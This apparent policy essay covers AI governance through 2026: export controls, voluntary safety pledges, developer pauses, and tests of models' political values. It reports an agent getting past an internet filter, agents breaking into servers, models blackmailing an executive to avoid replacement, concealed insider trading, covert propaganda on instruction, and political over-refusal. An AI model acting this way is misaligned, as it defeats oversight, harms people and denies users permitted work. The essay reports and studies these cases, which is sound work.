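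The shortage of analysts also used to limit surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to combine one person's location, browsing and spending records into a profile of their friends, health, religion and politics. Profiling 10 million people would take 20 million hours, or a year's work for about 10,000 analysts. If an AI model could produce each profile for 50 cents, all 10 million would cost $5 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a government could build a mass surveillance system from purchases that are each legal today. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it had intended.

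An "any lawful use" clause therefore gives Americans no more protection than existing law, which assumes that surveillance takes a lot of work. Anthropic's limit would have added some protection, but only against the use of Claude, and the department could switch to another model. Congress could require a warrant for bought data, which would bind every agency whichever model it used. This would also answer the government's objection, since elected officials would set the limit.

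### Export controls and the speed of government power

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic over its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. It is debatable how far this power covers a model that customers use over the internet, because the department has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export.

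These controls can change quickly. In April 2025 the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chips to China, and the company warned investors of a charge of about $5.5 billion. Three months later, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

A company that wants to challenge an export control has fewer legal arguments than Anthropic had in California. Lin relied partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies, but Congress exempted decisions under the export-control act from that kind of review. A company could still argue that the government had violated its constitutional rights, but it would have to persuade a judge to second-guess officials on national security. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to do that even under a statute that clearly authorized it to review the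 decision.

The laws written for AI safety work much more slowly. Hegseth went from his first threat to a formal designation in seven days, while SB 53 gives a developer 15 days just to report a critical safety incident. No state official can use the three frontier laws to halt a dangerous model, and the White House's pre-release review is voluntary. The federal government's fastest powers over developers come from laws on procurement and trade, which don't require officials to show that a model is unsafe. Officials could use them to contain a dangerous model, but also against a company that had displeased the president.

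## Do promises, politics and public pressure change what developers do?

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew one promise and kept another, though no statute required it to do either. On 24 February, a new version of its safety policy took effect without the company's old pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. On 26 February, Anthropic publicly refused to drop its limits on the military use of Claude. The federal ban came a day later and hurt the company badly.

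Promises and pressure sometimes change what developers do. They work best when developers lose little by complying or need something from the people applying the pressure. It is harder to find cases where they changed a decision to train or release a model, though OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of that work in August and September 2026.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

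Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept these commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

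The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure can't be right, because the commitment had three indicators and no company met all of them, so the average could be at most 20.8% with only five companies scoring above zero.

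A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had mostly promised to take these measures, not to publish evidence of them, and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the high scores also mean little. The average for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but many of the companies made no models that generate either and earned the points by default.

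All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements for sharing non-public information with the government. This suggests that companies kept the promises that suited them, but the study can't show what they would have done without them. Wang and colleagues want future pledges to come with public progress reports, partly to answer that question.

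### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them, according to the law firm Freshfields. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 of the 20 as having published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to do so.

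*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

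The median score was 18%. Anthropic led with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. None of the 12 companies described a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had yet thought of. Measuring risk was another weak area, where even the industry's best existing practices combined would earn only 39%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54% overall. The low scores therefore partly reflect SaferAI's deliberately demanding standard, but most companies could have done much better by copying one another.

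SaferAI scored what companies wrote, so a company could score well on promises it ignored, or badly because it described a careful programme poorly. The study mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. A draft of xAI's framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those on hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left them out.

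### Grading safety overall

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers more than promises. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies, and averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Developer | White House pledges, to end of 2024 | Seoul framework, 2025 | Overall safety grade, July 2026 |
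|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | None published | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F (0.33) |

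Companies scored lowest on what the institute calls existential safety, meaning plans for controlling future models that match or exceed human abilities, and none scored above D+. Of the eight companies that also appear in the institute's December 2025 edition, only Meta improved. The top companies' scores fell only slightly. OpenAI, for example, dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. The institute had also added indicators on military use and safety incidents, which may explain some of the decline.

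Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders share that concern. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. The objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

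Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he noted that more than half of them had answered it. But xAI, which had answered earlier rounds, skipped this one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65.

### When a promise becomes enforceable

Consumer-deception law can make a published promise enforceable, and so can SB 53's fines if the promise is in the framework that the statute requires. Neither can enforce a promise that the company has openly withdrawn, so the law gives developers more reason to update their promises than to fulfill them.

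Where a company writes down a promise may also matter. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older Responsible Scaling Policy. SaferAI scored the older document because it was more comprehensive. No court has considered whether SB 53 covers only the newer one, but if it does, some of Anthropic's more demanding promises remain voluntary under that statute.

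### Anthropic's pause pledge

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced the old pledge with promises of safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

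Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if the more careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities were harder to interpret than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act.

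The argument about competitors is coherent and could be right, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the developer. The new condition is also easy to escape. When several developers are similarly advanced, none has a significant lead, so each can cite the others as a reason to continue. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own pledges by July.

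Nobody outside the company could stop the change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, reports that no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences when the company made an earlier revision to the same policy in May 2025. SB 53 now requires developers to justify changes to the framework it covers, but gives no one the power to block them.

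Even a promise a company keeps may rule out less than people expect. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

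Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. Verification could be enough if each company would rather pause together than race, and is only afraid of stopping alone. But if each would rather keep going while the others pause, someone also has to punish cheating, and a voluntary pact can't do much to punish it. The three state legislators who proposed a pact in September called it a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, according to KTVU. It relies on independent verification, so it addresses the fear of stopping alone much better than the desire to get ahead while others pause.

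### How the state laws got weaker

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. More than 100 current and former employees of leading developers urged Governor Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it that September, after what Pho describes as an unusual intervention by eight members of Congress.

In his veto message, Newsom said that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on whether they were used in risky settings, which might give the public a false sense of security. This can't have been his whole reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of companies above the threshold.

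The evidence of influence is more direct for SB 53, since the legislature's analysis records that lawmakers made the bill's late cuts to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. In New York, the negotiations that removed the ban on unsafe releases also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York could have matched California's definitions, which saves companies some work, without cutting its fines by 90%.

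The industry didn't get everything it wanted. All three states still passed laws, Illinois added the audits that California had dropped, and the US Senate refused almost unanimously to block state AI laws. Developers also didn't always lobby on the same side. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen it after the July break-in. It is hard to know how much OpenAI gave up by asking, since by then the legislature was likely to revisit the law anyway.

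### Election money

Both sides also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it had raised $125 million in 2025. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. That month, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures are fundraising totals and plans, not actual spending.

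In November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. The act was then waiting for the governor's signature. The governor still signed it a month later, and Illinois passed a stricter law in 2026. But a super PAC can influence legislators without defeating anyone. A state politician who usually raises a few hundred thousand dollars might reasonably decide not to introduce an AI bill that could draw a multi-million-dollar campaign against them, and the public wouldn't hear about the bill.

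In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, and almost none follow how a bill's definitions change in committee. AI companies do follow those changes, which helps explain why popular laws pass but turn out to be narrow.

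### Employees, press and customers

Employees have some power because developers compete fiercely for them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested equity if they wouldn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. Within days, without an order from any regulator, OpenAI said it would drop the practice and release former employees from those agreements. The story was embarrassing, the practice also worried current staff, and the company gave up little by ending it.

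Concessions haven't lasted as well when more valuable business was at stake. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. By then the military market was larger, and Google's rivals were pursuing it and abandoning their bans on military work.

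Pressure worked faster on OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Critics attacked the deal as soon as OpenAI announced it in February 2026, and Sam Altman conceded that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Within days, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the clause on domestic surveillance. The pressure changed the contract's terms, but OpenAI kept the contract.

The effect of resignations is harder to assess. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit before his equity had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. He was also writing after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so the resignation was at most one reason for the essay among several. Anthropic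 committed unilaterally to the evaluators, and its public promise led Altman to promise the same for OpenAI, its closest rival. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

Promises, politics and public pressure all depend on people being able to speak out. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

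### Why developers paused in August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

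A broader pause followed in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

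No official ordered any of these pauses, but SB 53 may have had an indirect effect. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards during development, not just at release, once a model reaches the Critical level. A lawyer at OpenAI could have raised this in August, but the company hasn't said the law played any part.

The prospect of legal action or new legislation is a more plausible influence. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry into AI developers had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and by September a Senate investigation was also under way. After a second serious attack, OpenAI would have struggled to persuade a court or Congress that it had been careful. The European requests for information can't explain the August pause, because they went out on 29 August, the day after OpenAI restarted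 its big training run.

The timing of the pauses best fits the companies' own alarm. Each pause came soon after a specific technical failure or test result, and Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, also paused some of the work involved. The companies had commercial reasons to pause too. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors, who would have noticed another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. It isn't clear from the record how much each motive mattered, and people inside the company may not have distinguished between them.

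Both companies paused even though they had already weakened their pledges to do so, so a formal promise evidently isn't necessary. But the August pauses were short and limited, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after resuming its largest run. Shelving GPT-6.1 was a bigger sacrifice and is better evidence that a developer will hold back a model when it is worried enough, though it is weak evidence about a developer that isn't worried or would lose too much by waiting.

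### Can democracies check this much economic power?

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that seeking better laws or stronger public pressure misses the problem. In his view, modern law has never been mainly a check on private power. It creates corporations, protects their property and often makes the harm they do lawful. He argues that democracy doesn't correct this, because constitutions give citizens equal votes but put most economic power beyond the reach of those votes. He therefore thinks a democratic state that fails to hold such power to account is working as designed.

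Veitch also argues that the law has no way to address autonomous AI agents themselves. Law guides behaviour by setting out what people ought to do and punishing them if they don't. An AI agent isn't a legal person and doesn't fear punishment, so applying legal rules to it makes no more sense than reading a criminal statute to a horse. Veitch calls this condition "a-legality", meaning that the agent's conduct is neither legal nor illegal.

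The horse is a poor example for Veitch's purpose because, although courts don't try horses, they have long held owners liable when their animals trample a neighbour's crops. California is suing OpenAI, not its agents, and the suit doesn't depend on what the agents understood. Veitch's argument is stronger for software that runs across many computers with no identifiable owner, since there would be nobody to sue. None of the break-ins disclosed in 2026 involved such software.

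His broader claim about economic power explains a good deal, and it fits the veto of SB 1047, the shrinking fines and the return of military work. But he goes too far when he says that using law to control AI would mean abandoning the foundations of a capitalist economy, such as property and individual rights. The United States has both, yet it forbids companies to sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. AI developers have avoided a similar rule so far because they and their allies won particular political fights, and they could lose future ones.

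Developers have already lost some disputes. Veitch wrote that no court had yet punished a company for how it gathered its training data. Since then, Anthropic has agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. He could reply that the authors won because they too owned property, and that the court still let Anthropic train on books it had bought. OpenAI's abandoned plan to free its business from its non-profit's control is harder for him to explain, because the officials who could have blocked it were acting for the public rather than for a rival owner.

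The export controls of June 2026 were a harder constraint still. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, and that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. The government thus has power over a developer, since it can take one of the world's most capable models off the market in a week. But Congress had not voted on when officials should suspend an AI model, and it had largely shielded such orders from court review.

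## Do AI models follow law and democratic values?

When researchers ask leading AI models about politics, the answers mostly favour democracy. But several of these models refuse to write criticism of authoritarian rulers, and most models in one 2026 test promoted authoritarian views when instructed to. A model's stated opinions are therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if someone used it to break the law or seize power.

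### How values get into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and the model learns common opinions along with facts. Copyright and privacy law limit what a company may collect for training. A government that controls its country's press can also influence what the model learns, because articles from that press end up in the training data.

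The developer then trains the model on feedback. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. If the raters usually prefer a polite refusal to a rude poem about a president, the model learns to refuse. American law has almost no rules about what raters should prefer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that companies in China must screen their models for banned political content and retrain them to prevent it.

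Some developers also write down the values their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models must not engage in illegal activity. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. In a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model rewrites its own answers to fit written principles, then judges which of two answers fits them better. Those judgements replace much of the human feedback.

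No American statute requires a developer to write a document like Anthropic's constitution or prescribes its contents. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built for a particular customer may therefore have different values.

Finally, whoever runs the product can add instructions, usually in a "system prompt" that users don't see. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. A government that buys AI has the most control at this step, because it can write the prompt itself or specify one in a contract, and changes to it take effect within minutes.

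### What models say about democracy

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models in English and Mandarin. Five were American, two Chinese and one French. The models rated their agreement, from 1 to 6, with 30 statements from the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes. Most averaged below the midpoint of 3.5, so they leaned against authoritarianism, but they scored higher in Mandarin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, averaged 2.67 in English and 4.00 in Mandarin on the statement that young people most need strict discipline and the will to fight for family and country.

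The models also answered 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, and they were significantly more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin. When the researchers asked for role models from 222 nationalities, the answers often included authoritarian figures. That result is harder to interpret, because some countries have had few famous democratic leaders.

Training data probably explains much of the difference between languages. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a *Nature* study that tested this on Llama 2, an open Meta model trained on little or no Chinese state media. After the researchers trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, its answers were more favorable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original model called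 China an autocracy.

The researchers couldn't retrain closed models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. If language made no difference, these figures would be around 50%.

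The Llama experiment is good causal evidence, since the researchers controlled what text they added. It probably overstates the effect on an ordinary model, which is trained on the same articles mixed with far more text. Osmonbekov adds that the study doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. A state that censors its press for domestic reasons could influence foreign models unintentionally.

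It isn't clear how well questionnaires predict a model's behaviour. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States on multiple-choice items from 15 surveys of authoritarian attitudes, and on 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement on Saudi Arabia's politics. Finished models endorsed authoritarian views in about 1% to 8% of the writing tasks, far less often than in the surveys. Across models, the correlation between multiple-choice scores and behaviour in the writing tasks was 0.01. This is a problem for any study that relies only on the F-scale, a questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes.

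Asking models to explain their answers to the survey items worked better, with a correlation of 0.65, but other models had to judge the explanations. The judges caught only 38% of authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, so the researchers corrected for both errors. If the judges flagged 10% of a model's answers, the estimated true share would be (10 − 3) / (38 − 3), or 20%. Small errors in those two rates change the estimate a lot, and the margins of error are wide.

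Einwiller and colleagues found that a model's country of origin didn't predict how authoritarian its answers were. The models that stood out came from the United States (Grok 4.1), Europe (EuroLLM) and Russia (GigaChat). An earlier study, *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024), also found no sign that models favour their home country's leaders. But Einwiller and colleagues tested only two Chinese models and used only English, where such differences would be hardest to see. They also cite a study that found more authoritarian opinions in models from authoritarian countries.

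### What models refuse to discuss

Country of origin matters more for censorship. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on social media. The researchers generally asked each model each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

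Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. But the rate was about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, so not all the Chinese models were less accurate when they did answer.

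Pan and Xu think Chinese regulation may explain the refusals. Chinese training text doesn't seem to be the whole cause, because the models would then have answered freely in English, yet switching language made much less difference than switching between Chinese and foreign models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just worse at answering. The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least, was released before China's rules took effect in August 2023. But its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate, and Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation caused the censorship.

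The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern when it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses as American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In one dataset, 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones matched misleading Communist Party talking points, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

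CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. The White House had asked for its DeepSeek evaluation, and the report called Chinese models "adversary AI", as the South China Morning Post noted in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. Still, CAISI's censorship findings are consistent with Pan and Xu's.

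American models have a similar problem. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them, in English and from an Australian internet address, for political opinions, satirical poems and protest flyers about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five generally don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). With seven prompts and five repetitions, the test produced 13,524 usable responses.

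On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
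| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against Xi Jinping, sometimes responding that it didn't write such material about any political leader. The gap between freer and restrictive places was wider for this American model than for either DeepSeek model.

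Nothing required this caution, since the requests came from Australia, where such flyers are legal, and other American models wrote them without objection. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king when it refused to criticise him, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other freer places. Local law can't explain this, because Taiwan is a free democracy. The Board could not determine the cause, but the model may have learned to avoid topics that are contentious online or that raters thought risky.

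Llama 4 Maverick's refusals were at odds with its opinions. When it gave an opinion on whether users should support authorities in the restrictive countries, it always answered no, and nearly always cited human rights. Yet it refused every request for a flyer against Xi. A survey of its opinions alone would have rated it as pro-democratic and missed these refusals.

### What models do when told to break the law

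Much of the evidence on how AI models behave comes from simulations. In 2023, Apollo Research, a British AI safety group, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about a merger and had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It made the illegal trade about three-quarters of the time and usually hid the reason from its manager.

In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model found out that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced Claude's rate to 37%. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would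 blackmail someone in ordinary use. But they do show that both American and Chinese models could do something plainly illegal that nobody had asked for, as OpenAI's agents did on a real company's servers in July 2026.

AI models can also fail by obeying unlawful orders. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people and AI models carry out tasks for someone else, including reporting income for tax. The models were much more likely than the people to follow instructions to cheat outright. The people often refused, even though obeying would have earned them money.

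In a political version of this test, Einwiller and colleagues gave 17 models a system prompt telling them to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen became more authoritarian, often dramatically so in realistic writing tasks. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Russia's YandexGPT 5 resisted, which could not have been predicted from the developers' nationalities or their countries' laws. An operator with political motives could have used most of these models for covert propaganda without any technical skill.

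Testing whether a model would help someone seize power is harder, because the requests would rarely reveal that purpose. A president who wanted to ignore an election result might need lists of disloyal officials, summaries of their messages and drafts of emergency orders. Each of these tasks can be legitimate in another setting, and a model that sees one task at a time may be unable to tell what it is for. Under Anthropic's constitution, its models should refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, but a model with that instruction may still not recognise when it applies.

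### Agents designed to obey the law

Veitch argued that law can't guide an AI agent, partly because an agent doesn't fear punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers instead design agents to refuse to break the law, even when their owners order them to. The law would place duties directly on the agents without giving them the rights of legal persons.

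The strongest reason to want AI models to follow the law is the risk of government abuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that a state should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before it gives them government power. Today, an official who wants to break the law usually needs subordinates, who can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Replacing them with agents that follow every order would remove that check on government.

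Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a parallel for duties without personhood in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that are not legal persons, but criticises other parts of the proposal. Deciding which laws an agent should follow is a harder problem. An agent that obeyed every country's laws would refuse to insult the king of Thailand, and such refusals worried the Oversight Board. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, avoids this by asking for compliance with "some defined set" of laws, which someone would still have to choose.

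An AI agent that always obeyed the law would still allow whatever the law allows, including surveillance built from legally bought data. Officials would also dispute what the law means. If the Justice Department's lawyers declared a programme lawful and the agent disagreed, deferring to them would make it a weak check on the government, but refusing would mean overruling elected officials based on its own legal analysis. A sensible compromise would be to have agents refuse clearly illegal acts and refer doubtful ones to a human, ideally one outside the chain of command.

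The technical problems are at least as serious. Many acts are illegal only because of facts that may not be available to an agent, such as whether a client has permission to copy a file. Someone can also divide a crime into innocent-looking steps and give each to a different agent. If developers make agents refuse whenever legality is unclear, the agents will turn away security researchers and defence lawyers who have good reasons to ask about crime. And tests can't cover every situation, so an agent might follow the law reliably during an evaluation and still break it afterwards.

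Law-following AI is still a research programme. The Institute for Law &amp; AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 40 scholars, who did not necessarily agree. Getting AI models to avoid a short list of forbidden acts, such as hacking, fraud and interfering with elections, seems much more achievable than getting them to obey the whole legal code. Such a list would also cover much of the conduct that caused trouble in 2026.

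### Who chooses the values

For now, a developer's staff make most of the choices about how a model behaves. They write the specification, instruct the raters and decide which tests count. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic gives Claude 94% for political even-handedness on an evaluation the company designed. Customers who dislike how a model behaves can switch to another, but few will know what it has declined to tell them.

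In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. They proposed 1,127 principles and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The resulting public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in a standard test, and the two performed about equally well in language and maths. They also reflected similar political views, so at least in this case, changing who wrote the constitution had little effect on the model's politics.

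OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries in 2025 and compared their preferences with its Model Spec. It changed some passages as a result and declined to change others. These exercises gave the companies useful information and were more democratic than not consulting the public. But the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the public's role was only advisory.

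### The US order on ideological neutrality

The American government has intervened most directly as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, according to the summary in ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The order allows such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

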